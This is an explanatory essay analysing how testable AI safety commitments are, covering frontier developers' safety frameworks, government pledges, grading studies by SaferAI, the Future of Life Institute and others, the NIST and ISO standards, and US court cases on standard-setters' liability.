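# Why AI safety guidance avoids falsifiable commitments, and how that could change

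## What makes a safety commitment testable?

AI safety guidance is published advice, standards and promises about how to build and release AI without causing serious harm. Governments, standards bodies, consultancies and AI companies write it. Much of it concerns a few severe risks from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Such a model might carry out large cyberattacks, automate AI research faster than people can keep control of the results, or help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon.

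The largest developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, each publish a safety framework that describes how the company tests its models for severe risks and what it will do about them. Developers call these tests evaluations. Most frameworks name capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which stronger protections must apply. Some protections limit what users can get out of a model, while others guard its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because anyone who steals them can strip out the safeguards and run the model privately.

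A commitment is testable, or falsifiable, if it states in advance what observable facts would show that it had been broken. The word "falsifiable" comes from the philosophy of science, where it describes a claim that some possible observation would contradict. A commitment can be testable without being strict. For example, a promise to publish a one-page safety report by 1 March is testable but nearly worthless. A promise to keep humanity safe is far more ambitious, but nobody could show that a company had broken it until it was too late to matter.

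### Advice, predictions and commitments

Guidance often mixes advice, predictions and commitments, which fail in different ways. "Developers should test a model before release" is advice. It may be poor, but it is not false, and its author cannot break it.

A prediction can be false without anyone having broken a promise. In September 2023, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals, set out the idea behind today's frameworks in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*. METR also forecast there that within a few months more than one developer would have adopted "a reasonably strong initial RSP". If no company had done so, METR would have been wrong, but it would not have broken a commitment.

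A commitment binds its author to act. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a fill-in template for smaller developers, includes a line that commits the company to a yearly outside audit of its compliance. A company that adopted that line and went a year without an audit would have broken its commitment, whatever its reasons.

Much guidance falls between these forms, and where it falls usually depends on the verb. "We intend to" describes a present state of mind, so a company that later acts otherwise can truthfully say that it had intended to keep its word. xAI's framework is one of the few that contain numerical thresholds, but it introduces them as measures that the company "may utilize", according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Other texts are worded as promises but don't specify an action. In December 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia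 and Microsoft were among the signatories of the ten Dumfries House Principles, which are meant to create "a human-centred approach" to AI, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. It is hard to name a product launch that would violate that aim.

### The seven parts

Outsiders can hold a company to a safety commitment if it has seven things: a trigger, a way to measure the trigger, a response, a deadline, someone who can observe both the trigger and the response, a rule for amending the commitment, and a consequence for breaking it.

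The trigger is the condition that brings the promised response into force. It can be as simple as a date or a product release. For dangerous capabilities it is usually a threshold, but companies sometimes name a danger without setting one. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework listed sophisticated cyberattacks as a serious risk but said that the threshold and the safeguards "are not clear at present" (quoted in Anterola, Ball and colleagues, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, 2026), so there was no threshold for a model to cross.

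Even a stated threshold needs a measurement. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold applies when a model gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". Uplift is the extra ability that a person gains from the model. The threshold doesn't specify how much uplift is sufficient, so two competent evaluators could read it faithfully, examine the same model and disagree about whether it applies. METR's template has blanks for scores on named tests. One is a multiple-choice test on laboratory protocols, on which human experts score 79 percent. Once a company fills in the blank, a model's score determines whether it is over the limit. But the score may be a poor measure of the danger, and METR acknowledges in the template that simple tests are only an approximate proxy for risky capabilities.

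When a commitment doesn't specify how to measure compliance, outsiders end up devising their own test. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises they had made to the US government from 2023. The promises contained no "decidable criteria", so the researchers broke them into 30 yes-or-no questions. A pledge about "protecting children" became the question of whether the company takes steps to protect children, and almost any documented step would count as a yes.

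The response is what the company must do once a model meets the trigger, but an "or" in the commitment can let the company choose a much weaker action. Under Google DeepMind's first framework, if a model reached the test thresholds before its protections were ready, the company would pause deployment or development, "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests. The company could therefore have kept its promise by running more tests, without pausing. Amazon promises "appropriate safeguards" but decides for itself what is appropriate.

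Without a deadline, no one can show that a company is late in keeping a promise. Google DeepMind also said in that first framework that it would match protections to thresholds as its understanding of the risks improved, but it set no date for doing so. Under METR's template, a company repeats its full evaluation at least every six months, and also for any model trained with four times the effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better methods) of the last one tested. If it cannot confirm within four weeks of starting an evaluation that its security matches the model's abilities, it halts further frontier development. After those four weeks, someone with access to the company's records could tell whether it had kept this commitment.

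Someone must be able to check whether a company has kept its commitment. Anterola and colleagues point out that companies often rely on internal, proprietary tests, so third parties struggle to verify that a model has crossed a threshold. The company's response can be just as hard to observe. Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on the promise to protect model weights and gave 11 of them zero, but a zero meant only that the researchers had found no public document showing compliance. Some of those companies may have had good security and a sound reason not to describe it, and outsiders can't distinguish them from companies with poor security.

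Rules for amending a commitment matter because a company cannot break a promise that it may rewrite on the day it falls due. METR's *Published company policies* archives nine versions of Anthropic's framework, from the September 2023 original to version 3.4, with four dated between February and May 2026. Revision is not bad faith in a field this young. METR's template allows it if a named committee reviews each change at least two weeks before adoption and the company publishes the change with a log of earlier versions. This rules out overnight edits, but the public would still learn of the new terms only when they took effect.

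People can prove that a company broke a commitment even if the breach has no consequence, but a consequence gives them a reason to look for breaches and gives the company a reason to avoid them. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House pact on internal controls and independent audits. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, described it as a continuation of self-regulation. If the pact is only "morally binding", the only penalty for breaking it is damage to the company's reputation.

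### The if-then form

Most of these parts fit into a conditional promise. Holden Karnofsky's 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, explains the form: if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, or the developer delays the model. Karnofsky had worked with METR on the original idea. By February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* described such if-then commitments as a key part of company frameworks.

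Conditional commitments appeal partly for political reasons. People who expect dangerous models soon can sign the same commitment as people who never expect them, because the first group thinks it will require strong protections before long and the second thinks it will require little more than some tests.

Karnofsky's main example is a model that acts as an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make such a weapon, and fewer still want to. A model that could replace the expert would enable many more people to make one. Training the model to refuse is not enough, because users find "jailbreaks", patterns of dialogue that get around the refusals, and anyone who holds the weights can undo the training. The promised response therefore has two parts, one about what users can extract and one about theft of the weights.

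The most exact figures in the example are in the paper's endnotes, and Karnofsky hedges them with "perhaps" and "for instance". Set against the seven parts, the example looks like this:

| Part | What the example contains | Precise or open |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | With the model's advice, a malicious actor with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, has a substantial chance (for instance, over 10 percent) of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon | Precise on the actor and the odds; open on how much damage is catastrophic |
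| Measurement | An ideal experiment and several cheaper substitutes | Open: no chosen test and no pass mark |
| Response | A determined user must "reliably fail" to get the advice, and theft of the weights by terrorists must be "highly unlikely"; otherwise the developer may not deploy or even store the model | Precise on the fallback; open on how reliable and how unlikely |
| Deadline | Protections must come before deployment or storage | Precise as an order of events, with no calendar date |
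| Observer | Outside auditors, once a qualified profession exists | Open |
| Amendment | An expectation of frequent revision | Open |
| Consequence | Regulation at a later stage | Open |

Company thresholds for the same danger are mostly less specific than Karnofsky's. OpenAI's applies when a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat, but it doesn't specify a budget, time limit or probability. It is more specific than Karnofsky's in one respect, because it uses the tools available in 2021 as the baseline for comparison.

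The hardest problem is measurement. The ideal experiment would give ordinary people a laboratory, a model and an instruction to build a biological weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model. Nobody can run that experiment. Researchers can instead have participants work on a harmless pathogen that poses similar difficulties, or have a human expert play the part of a future model over a chat channel to learn where advice helps most. The most common method in 2024 was to ask the model questions that are easier than the real task, which takes much less effort. A model that fails these questions probably cannot advise someone building a weapon, but passing them does not show that it can.

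Karnofsky's remedy is a buffer that requires the company to act when a test suggests that the danger is near, without waiting for proof that it has arrived. Anthropic's first framework used this approach, calling for evaluations at every fourfold increase in effective compute and setting a sixfold safety margin so that a model could not become dangerous between two tests. A buffer makes the promise easier to check because the trigger becomes a test result instead of a fact that nobody can observe.

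Karnofsky presented all of this as unfinished, calling the work "experimenting and prototyping". He predicts that voluntary promises alone will not hold companies back from large commercial opportunities, and he allows for an escape clause that releases a company when a less careful rival is about to overtake it. This form of commitment also suits some dangers badly, because there may be no single threshold to write down when harm builds up through many small incidents.

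### How safety frameworks arose

In its September 2023 text, METR asked for five components: limits on dangerous capability, the protections needed, evaluations to catch early warning signs, a response that could include a pause, and accountability to outsiders. METR therefore asked for triggers, measurements, responses and observers from the start. Some readers worried that METR would seem to be offering such policies as a good substitute for regulation, and METR edited the text in October 2023. In the edited version, METR expects voluntary commitments to be insufficient and does not intend them to replace regulation.

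Anthropic published the first company framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, the same month and credited ARC Evals with originating the approach. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever its safety measures fell behind its models, but later changed that promise. OpenAI followed in December 2023 with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, which barred the release of any model whose risk remained above "medium" after safeguards and the further development of any model whose risk remained above "high". Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024.

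Governments then took up the idea. At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and four more joined later. They agreed to assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and, as appropriate, during training. They also agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless mitigated, to explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds, and to describe the processes they "intend to follow" if a model reached one. In the extreme case, they committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". They promised to assign responsibility and resources internally, and to be open about implementation except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit.

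A footnote to the Seoul text specified that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". Yet each company was to write its own thresholds, and may change them if it explains the change publicly. The document's strongest promise, to stop altogether, therefore depends on thresholds that the company itself controls, and there is no penalty for breaching them.

One Seoul promise did have a deadline, and anyone could check online whether it was kept. Every signatory was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counted eight of the twenty signatories as not having honoured the promise by November 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six of them, including Mistral AI, Inflection AI and Zhipu AI, as having published no framework. Of the other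 two, IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

By METR's count, twelve companies had a framework by December 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) noted that over half of these frameworks had appeared that year, which suggests that the deadline had some effect. All twelve have provisions on accountability and updates, but only nine have capability thresholds and eight have conditions for halting development. Only seven have provisions on drawing out a model's full abilities during evaluations, without which a model may score below a threshold that it could cross.

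Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has required large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) report in *Trust but Verify* that the law has inspired similar schemes in New York and Illinois. As legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller documents. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, judged in its scorecard, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), that even these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who decides.

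## How much of today's AI safety guidance could anyone be shown to have broken?

Outsiders could prove a breach of relatively few of the promises in today's company safety documents, and most of those are about procedure. Researchers who graded the documents in detail found some firm promises about how often a company tests its models or hires an auditor, but far fewer about how dangerous a model may become before the company must act. Companies that do make such promises usually give no number or let their executives decide.

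### What the frameworks leave blank

The most detailed grading comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria. The criteria come from an earlier proposal that adapts risk management in aviation, nuclear power and finance to AI. They fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them with safeguards, and governing the process.

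Each criterion has a checklist and a scale from 0 percent (not mentioned) to 100 percent (exemplary). Firm wording such as "we will" scores higher than discretionary wording such as "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three groups of criteria and another scored governance. Two others then reviewed all the scores.

OpenAI's score for risk tolerance, the most risk that a company will accept, shows how the weighting works. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This earned 50 percent for describing a limit in words, 10 percent for putting part of it in numbers, and zero for a complete numerical limit, because OpenAI doesn't specify what probability of such harm it would accept. The three scores average 20 percent and count for four-fifths of the risk tolerance score. The other fifth, for the process by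 which a company sets its limit, was zero. OpenAI therefore got 16 percent, and only Meta did better.

Overall scores ran from 8 percent for Cohere, a Canadian developer, to 33 percent for OpenAI and 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. The criteria closest to testability produced these results:

| What the framework should contain | Scores of the twelve companies |
|---|---|
| A maximum acceptable risk, stated as a probability multiplied by a severity | 0% for all |
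| A promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings | 0% for all |
| A numerical pass mark for safeguards against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1% | None above 10% |
| Numerical capability thresholds | None above 25% |
| A rule for halting development when safeguards fall short | Best score 50%, shared by four companies |
| A schedule for repeating evaluations | Anthropic 100%, Naver 90%; seven companies at 10% or below |
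| Outside audits or reviews | G42 90%, Anthropic 75%; the rest at 50% or below |

Even the good scores at the bottom of the table concern procedure. Anthropic promised a review by outsiders about once a year, but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Reviewers could find that the company had skipped a required step, but it was not their job to judge whether the safeguards worked. (The researchers scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, which the company has since replaced.)

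More exact thresholds are possible. One of OpenAI's applies when AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains this for several months. Someone with the company's records could at least attempt that calculation. Google DeepMind's framework has become less exact. Version 2.0 gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace of AI progress as an example of substantial acceleration, while version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates".

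Stelling and colleagues conclude that vague commitments make it difficult to determine whether a company has kept them. They consider current frameworks more useful to a company for its own learning than to outsiders for holding it to account. They accept that flexibility may suit learning while so much about AI risk is uncertain.

The Future of Life Institute found much the same weakness in the latest comparable grading, published in July 2026. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic had the highest overall grade, a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Anthropic also had the highest grade for safety frameworks, a B-, but the institute still advised it to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones. At xAI, reviewers found no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a decision about deployment. An outsider could therefore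 prove that a model had crossed xAI's threshold without proving that xAI had broken a promise.

### Who can set a promise aside

Some promises are untestable because someone in the company is allowed to overrule them. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, looked for provisions that allow this in the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework. They used affordance theory, which studies how objects make actions easier, harder or impossible for their users, treating the framework as the object and coding each clause.

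In their scheme, a clause "demands" an action if nobody can work around it, and "requests" the action if somebody can. It "encourages" an action by favouring it, "allows" an action by leaving it open, and "refuses" an action by ruling it out.

One clause concerns the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of OpenAI leaders that recommends safeguards for dangerous models. It lets the chief executive, or a person the chief executive designates, make decisions without the group, because "the SAG does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The clause's code depends on who is acting. It is "allows" for the chief executive, who can bypass the group's risk evaluation, and "refuses" for the group, which cannot block the decision. The chief executive could therefore ignore every recommendation without breaking the clause.

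Under another clause, a committee of OpenAI's board oversees these decisions, and the board may reverse them. Coggins and colleagues coded this clause as a request for accountability. They found no clause that demands an evaluation of any risk, and they found requests for evaluation in only three of the 24 risk categories in a catalogue compiled at MIT.

The coding doesn't fully support their conclusion that the framework guarantees nothing. One of their reasons is that the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file", but by that standard even the strictest document would guarantee nothing. Some of the codes are also debatable. OpenAI dropped the labels "low" and "medium" from its framework because they had played no part in its operations. The researchers coded this as encouraging the release of models with medium capability for severe harm, although "allows" seems closer. The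 framework also has at least one condition that OpenAI could break. OpenAI may relax its safeguards in response to a rival's dangerous model only if, among other things, it publicly acknowledges doing so. If it relaxed them in secret, a leaked document could prove the breach.

The finding about the chief executive is more solid, because anyone can check it by reading the clause. It also explains how OpenAI could come second in SaferAI's study. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90 percent each for having an advisory committee and for its board committee, but only 50 percent for the advisory group's power to challenge management. OpenAI scores well for having safety bodies, even though its leadership can overrule the main one. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still recommending that OpenAI remove the leadership's power to do this.

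### Which promises outsiders could check

The 2023 promises to the White House came with no reporting system, so Wang and colleagues scored each company using only what it had published about itself by the end of 2024. On average, the 16 companies met 53 percent of the 30 yes-or-no items, with OpenAI at 83 percent and Apple at 13 percent. The scores are more informative for some kinds of promises than for others.

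Promises to publish something were the easiest to check. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps to market them, and all except Apple listed uses for which their models were unsuitable. Promises to pay outsiders for reporting flaws were nearly as easy to check, because a bounty has to be publicized to attract reports. Eight companies scored zero on that commitment, most of them probably because they had no such scheme.

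Promises about internal conduct were much harder to check. Only Anthropic mentioned a programme to detect threats from its own staff. Only OpenAI and Anthropic scored points for sharing information with the government, because both had signed agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, then the government's testing body for AI. As with the security of model weights, a company that scored zero may have kept its promise without disclosing it.

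A high score can be just as uninformative. The commitment to label AI-generated audio and images had the highest average, 92 percent, partly because half of the companies received credit despite making no models that produce either. The vague promise to protect children was also easy to satisfy. Meta got the point for working with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The promise included no standard for weighing that work against the effects of encryption.

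### Agreement between graders

Two of the researchers scored every White House item separately and agreed on 363 of 480, or 75.6 percent. That agreement is weaker than it sounds, because two people answering at random, each saying yes 53 percent of the time, would agree on about half of the items. The researchers disagreed roughly half as often as chance would produce, even though they had designed the yes-or-no questions to be decidable. They name ambiguous wording in the commitments as a core source of the disagreement, along with uneven detail in what companies publish.

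SaferAI's study has no comparable figure, because its reviewers discussed the scores until few disagreements remained. But it publishes the quotation and reasoning behind each of the 780 scores, so readers can check them. The totals are inexact. Anthropic's is 34 percent in the main text and 35 percent in an appendix, so its one-point lead over OpenAI means little.

The Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential and lets each expert decide how much weight an indicator deserves. A published C could mean that every expert chose C or that they split between B and D. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that several of the seven experts are also known for their concern about advanced AI. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights and leave customers to add their own safety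 controls. That objection has some force against the overall grade, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has no safety framework after promising at Seoul to publish one.

Anthropic and OpenAI take the first two places in all three assessments, although their order varies. The rankings differ below them, with SaferAI's researchers putting Meta a point above Google DeepMind and the institute grading Google DeepMind well above Meta. Stelling and colleagues attribute such differences to scope, saying that they scored only the wording of frameworks, while other graders also count safety research and reports on individual models. The institute's grades for safety frameworks are not an independent check on SaferAI's scores, because its experts used SaferAI's indicators and some of SaferAI's evidence.

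### Criteria from aviation and nuclear power

AI companies could reasonably object to the standard behind the low scores. Aviation and nuclear power developed their practices over decades, largely by learning from accidents. An airline regulator can set a maximum failure rate because engineers have long records of failures. No such record exists for AI-assisted biological attacks, so a company that published a probability might be making it up. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria are aspirational and that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

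They also offer a fairer comparison, the "peer ceiling", which is the score a company would get if it copied the best existing text for each criterion from any of the twelve frameworks. The ceiling is 51 percent, nearly three times the median. For governance it is 75 percent against a median of 20 percent, so most companies have not adopted practices, such as audits and board committees, that others in the industry have already put in writing. For risk analysis, which includes limits and thresholds, the ceiling is only 28 percent against a median of 17 percent. The field's immaturity is therefore a plausible excuse for leaving out numerical thresholds, but a poor one for leaving out audits.

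The peer ceiling has its own weakness. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the best score belongs to a company outside the five leading developers, and a company with less capable models can promise a great deal while giving up little. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, came third overall and has some of the highest governance scores. The researchers also disclose that SaferAI had helped write G42's framework.

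The scores also don't directly measure testability. Some criteria give credit for a good safety culture or a serious tone from leadership, which no outsider could check. Others give credit for having a threshold, whether or not it is low enough to catch a dangerous model in time. A median of 18 percent doesn't mean outsiders could test 18 percent of the promises, and none of these studies measured that share.

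### Wording and conduct

More precise wording would help little if companies ignored it. Stelling and colleagues did not compare the frameworks with what companies do, but they suggest doing so in future research. The International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025) noted only that implementation of the frameworks "can be mixed".

The White House scores offer some indirect evidence. All 16 companies signed nearly the same text, yet their scores ranged from 13 to 83 percent, so differences in wording cannot explain the spread. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74 percent, while the other ten averaged 41 percent. The members may take safety more seriously, or they may publish more.

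xAI shows that a company can be specific about a danger and still fail to keep its word. Its framework sets out five steps by which someone could use AI to develop a biological or chemical weapon, the most detailed account of this kind that SaferAI found. But in July 2025 xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests and limits, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. Outsiders noticed because the promise was about publication.

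Judging companies by counting their proven breaches is risky because it can favor those that promise less. Anthropic promised to repeat its evaluations on a fixed schedule, so it could be caught missing a deadline. Cohere's framework contains no schedule, so the company could stop testing for a year without breaking it.

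## Why do standards bodies and consultancies avoid saying what counts as failure?

Standards bodies avoid defining failure mainly because they write one document for every kind of user, and competing interests often have to agree on the wording. Consultancies and auditors also have a commercial reason, since they would risk failing the clients who pay them. Fear of lawsuits probably adds to the caution, although US courts have held standard-setters liable for saying nothing as well as for setting a bad number. Some of these reasons are documented, while others are only inferred from incentives.

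### What NIST and ISO require

Two general guides to AI risk apply well beyond the frontier companies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission issued the standard ISO/IEC 42001 the same year.

*Framing Risk* (2023), the opening chapter of NIST's voluntary framework, defines a risk by how probable an event is and how bad its consequences would be. But the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance". If no law or industry guideline settles the matter, "organizations should define reasonable risk tolerance". No user could fail to follow this advice, because the framework contains no figure that separates a reasonable tolerance from an unreasonable one. A company that accepted a one percent yearly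 chance of disaster could claim to have followed it as faithfully as a company that accepted a one-in-a-million chance.

NIST comes closest to defining failure in a passage on unacceptable risk, such as where "catastrophic risks are present". In those cases, development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage the risks sufficiently. But NIST doesn't set a level at which risk becomes unacceptable or say who decides. OpenAI and Anthropic publish safety frameworks because they think their models could contribute to catastrophes. One reader of NIST's passage could conclude that both companies should have stopped, and another that their safeguards already manage the risk well enough.

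ISO/IEC 42001 is stricter in form. It is a management-system standard, which sets out how an organisation should run itself, and outside auditors can certify organisations that conform to it. India adopted the text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024). Many of the standard's clauses use "shall", the word standards bodies reserve for requirements, so an organisation can fail an audit. An auditor could refuse to certify a company that had no written AI policy, or whose managers had never approved the risks that remained after its safeguards.

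The company largely decides what goes in those documents. It must set its own criteria for "distinguishing acceptable from non-acceptable risks". It must also compare its safeguards with a list in the standard's annex, but it may omit any listed safeguard if it records a justification, such as its own risk assessment finding the safeguard unnecessary. A reckless company could therefore conform if its records were complete, and poor records would rule out even a careful one.

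Another clause requires a company's objectives for AI to "be measurable (if practicable)". This seems hard to fail, because a company with an unmeasurable objective can answer that measurement was impracticable, and the standard has no test of practicability. Organisations must also determine whether climate change is a relevant issue, but one that decides it isn't has still complied. The most demanding clause requires a company to design its risk assessment so that repeated assessments can give "consistent, valid and comparable results". An auditor could check this by having two teams assess the same system and comparing their answers, though the standard doesn't specify how much disagreement is too much.

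### Breadth, consensus and antitrust

The best-documented reason for general wording is that the guidance is meant to apply widely, as the standard-setters themselves state. NIST's *Appendix D* lists the framework's design aims, including being "outcome-focused and non-prescriptive" and "universally applicable to any AI technology". NIST also intends it for organisations of all sizes and in all sectors. ISO/IEC 42001 applies to any organisation "regardless of size, type and nature". No single threshold could suit all these users, since a 2 percent error rate would be excellent in a tool that recommends films but intolerable in one that controls train signals.

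Breadth is only part of the explanation. In 2024 NIST published a companion profile on generative AI for a narrower audience, but still suggested that organisations set their own minimum thresholds for deployment.

NIST also gives a scientific reason, which is the lack of consensus on "robust and verifiable measurement methods" for AI risk. It warns that measures can be too simple, that people can game them, and that laboratory results may differ from those in real use. It adds that being unable to measure a risk doesn't mean the risk is either high or low. This is a good reason not to publish a number for every danger, but a weaker reason to leave out questions that need no measurement, such as who must decide, by when, and who outside the organisation must hear of it.

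ISO also needs national standards bodies to approve its drafts. A draft international standard passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it. Before that vote, the committee tries to resolve any sustained opposition from an important interest. A word like "acceptable" gives few members a reason to object, whereas some country's companies would fail to meet any particular limit. This probably contributed to the wording of ISO/IEC 42001, but that is an inference, because the published standard doesn't record any numbers that members proposed and rejected. The explanation doesn't apply to NIST, which collected public comments and then decided on the text itself.

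Consensus bodies agree on numbers when they have a settled way to measure something. They have specified the depth of swimming pools and the thickness of electrical wires for decades, and some of those numbers have led to lawsuits.

Part of that litigation concerned antitrust law, because competitors who write a standard together may use it to shut out a rival. In 1980 steel companies feared that the National Electrical Code, which many US state and local governments adopt as law, would approve plastic conduit (tubing that protects electrical wires). Steel interests recruited 230 people to join the association that writes the code and vote against the proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390. A maker of plastic conduit sued one of the steel companies, and in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* (1988) the Supreme Court refused to exempt that company from antitrust law.

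A pass mark for AI models could lead to similar claims if only the largest developers could reach it. In the October 2002 legal paper *Industry Standards As a Source Of Liability*, Biddle, Green and colleagues warn that standards written by competitors may break antitrust law "unless their procompetitive effects are substantial". But the conduit case was brought against a member company for packing a meeting, not against the association, and Congress reduced the antitrust exposure of standards bodies in 2004. Antitrust may make companies careful about what they discuss in a committee, but there is little evidence that it kept thresholds out of AI guidance. It explains even less about guidance from NIST, which is a government agency.

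### Can people harmed by a standard sue its author?

In the United States, a person who sues for negligence must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and harmed them by breaching it. A standards body has no contract with the public, so courts have mostly argued over whether it owes the public such a duty.

The California Court of Appeal held in *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp* (1969) that a company that endorses a product for its own gain must take ordinary care in doing so. Hearst published the magazine *Good Housekeeping* and let advertisers use its seal of approval. A woman alleged that she had bought shoes because they carried the seal, then slipped on her vinyl kitchen floor the same day and was severely injured. Hearst argued that calling the products "good ones" was only an opinion. The court rejected this because the whole purpose of the seal was to persuade people to buy.

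The court decided only that the case could go ahead, not that the shoes were dangerous or that Hearst had been careless. It also refused to make Hearst liable without fault. Later courts kept the ruling narrow. In *Walters v. Seventeen Magazine* (1987), the California Court of Appeal noted that no other reported decision in the state had held a publisher liable for a product it advertised. Severson & Werson, a law firm, describes a later case over chickens with a humane-treatment certificate, where the plaintiff could not use the Hanberry theory because nobody had been physically injured.

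Vague wording has protected others, though it did not protect Hearst. In *Levay v. AARP, Inc* (Tushnet, 2019), customers of AARP, an association for older Americans, said they had understood its endorsement to mean that certain insurance was the best for seniors. The court found "best" too vague and subjective to support a claim.

In *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996), the New Jersey Supreme Court heard a case against an association that set standards for blood banks. William Snyder contracted HIV from a transfusion during heart surgery in August 1984, before any direct test for the virus was in use. Blood banks could have screened donors indirectly by testing for signs of hepatitis B, since many people at risk of AIDS also had those signs. The federal Centers for Disease Control had proposed such tests in January 1983. The association opposed them, arguing that they were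 unnecessary, cost too much and would waste too much blood.

A jury found the association negligent for not recommending the substitute test and held it responsible for 30 percent of the damages, or $405,000. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict. The association inspected and accredited its members, and the director of the blood bank that supplied Snyder's transfusion called its standards "basically the Bible of the blood center". The director testified that his staff would have run the test if the association had recommended it. One judge dissented, arguing that a body with a nearly governmental role should be liable only if it acted in bad faith.

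The Washington Court of Appeals, in *Meneely v. S.R. Smith, Inc.* (2000), considered a standard that did contain numbers. The National Spa and Pool Institute, a trade association, had set minimum dimensions for a type of home pool, including a depth of seven feet six inches, and allowed a certain diving board on it. In 1974 a research firm hired by the institute reported that water alone would not slow a diver enough to prevent a dangerous impact with the bottom. The institute kept its standard and published a brochure that taught divers to steer upwards. In 1991 Shawn Meneely, aged 16, dived from such a board and broke his neck, which paralysed him from the neck down.

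The jury held the institute responsible for 60 percent of his $11 million in damages, and the court agreed that it owed him a duty. Under the ruling, a body that takes on the task of setting safety standards must change them or warn people once it learns that they pose a risk. Two associations had told the court that such liability would discourage research and make products less safe overall. The court replied that its ruling was narrow, since the institute had commissioned the study that revealed the danger and then done nothing to warn consumers. In August 2002, facing more such claims, the institute filed for bankruptcy.

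Other courts have disagreed about whether standards bodies owe this duty. A New York court cleared a tyre association because it neither monitored nor required the use of its standards, according to *Trade Association Tort Liability*. Alabama's Supreme Court held in 1990 that the pool institute owed the public a duty even though it didn't control its members, and a federal court in Florida followed that ruling after widespread roof failures in Hurricane Andrew. On blood testing, courts in New York and Louisiana followed the Snyder decision. But a California court that considered the same association's conduct in the same period rejected the New Jersey court's reasoning on foreseeability, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2000).

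These cases offer mixed lessons for a body considering whether to put a number into AI guidance. The pool institute's numbers helped Meneely's lawyers, because experts could compare the pool with the published dimensions and testify that the two were practically the same. If the standard had asked only for a pool "deep enough for safe diving", the institute could have answered that a pool in which a diver broke his neck had never met it. But the blood banks' association was liable for failing to make a recommendation, so vague guidance would not have protected it. In both cases the body was influential and had evidence of the danger. A body that sets an influential number therefore takes on a continuing duty to follow the evidence and revise the number, and the expense of doing so is a reason to leave the number out.

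Biddle and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that lawyers encourage vague wording. They advise trade associations to present their standards as "general guidance only" and to use words such as "guidelines" or "principles" instead of "standards". Their model is Responsible Care, the US chemical industry's safety programme. When an injured person tried to use it against Dow Chemical, a federal appeals court found that its language "paints with a broad brush" and was too general to be a standard the company could breach. A federal court in Alabama rejected a similar argument against Eastman Chemical.

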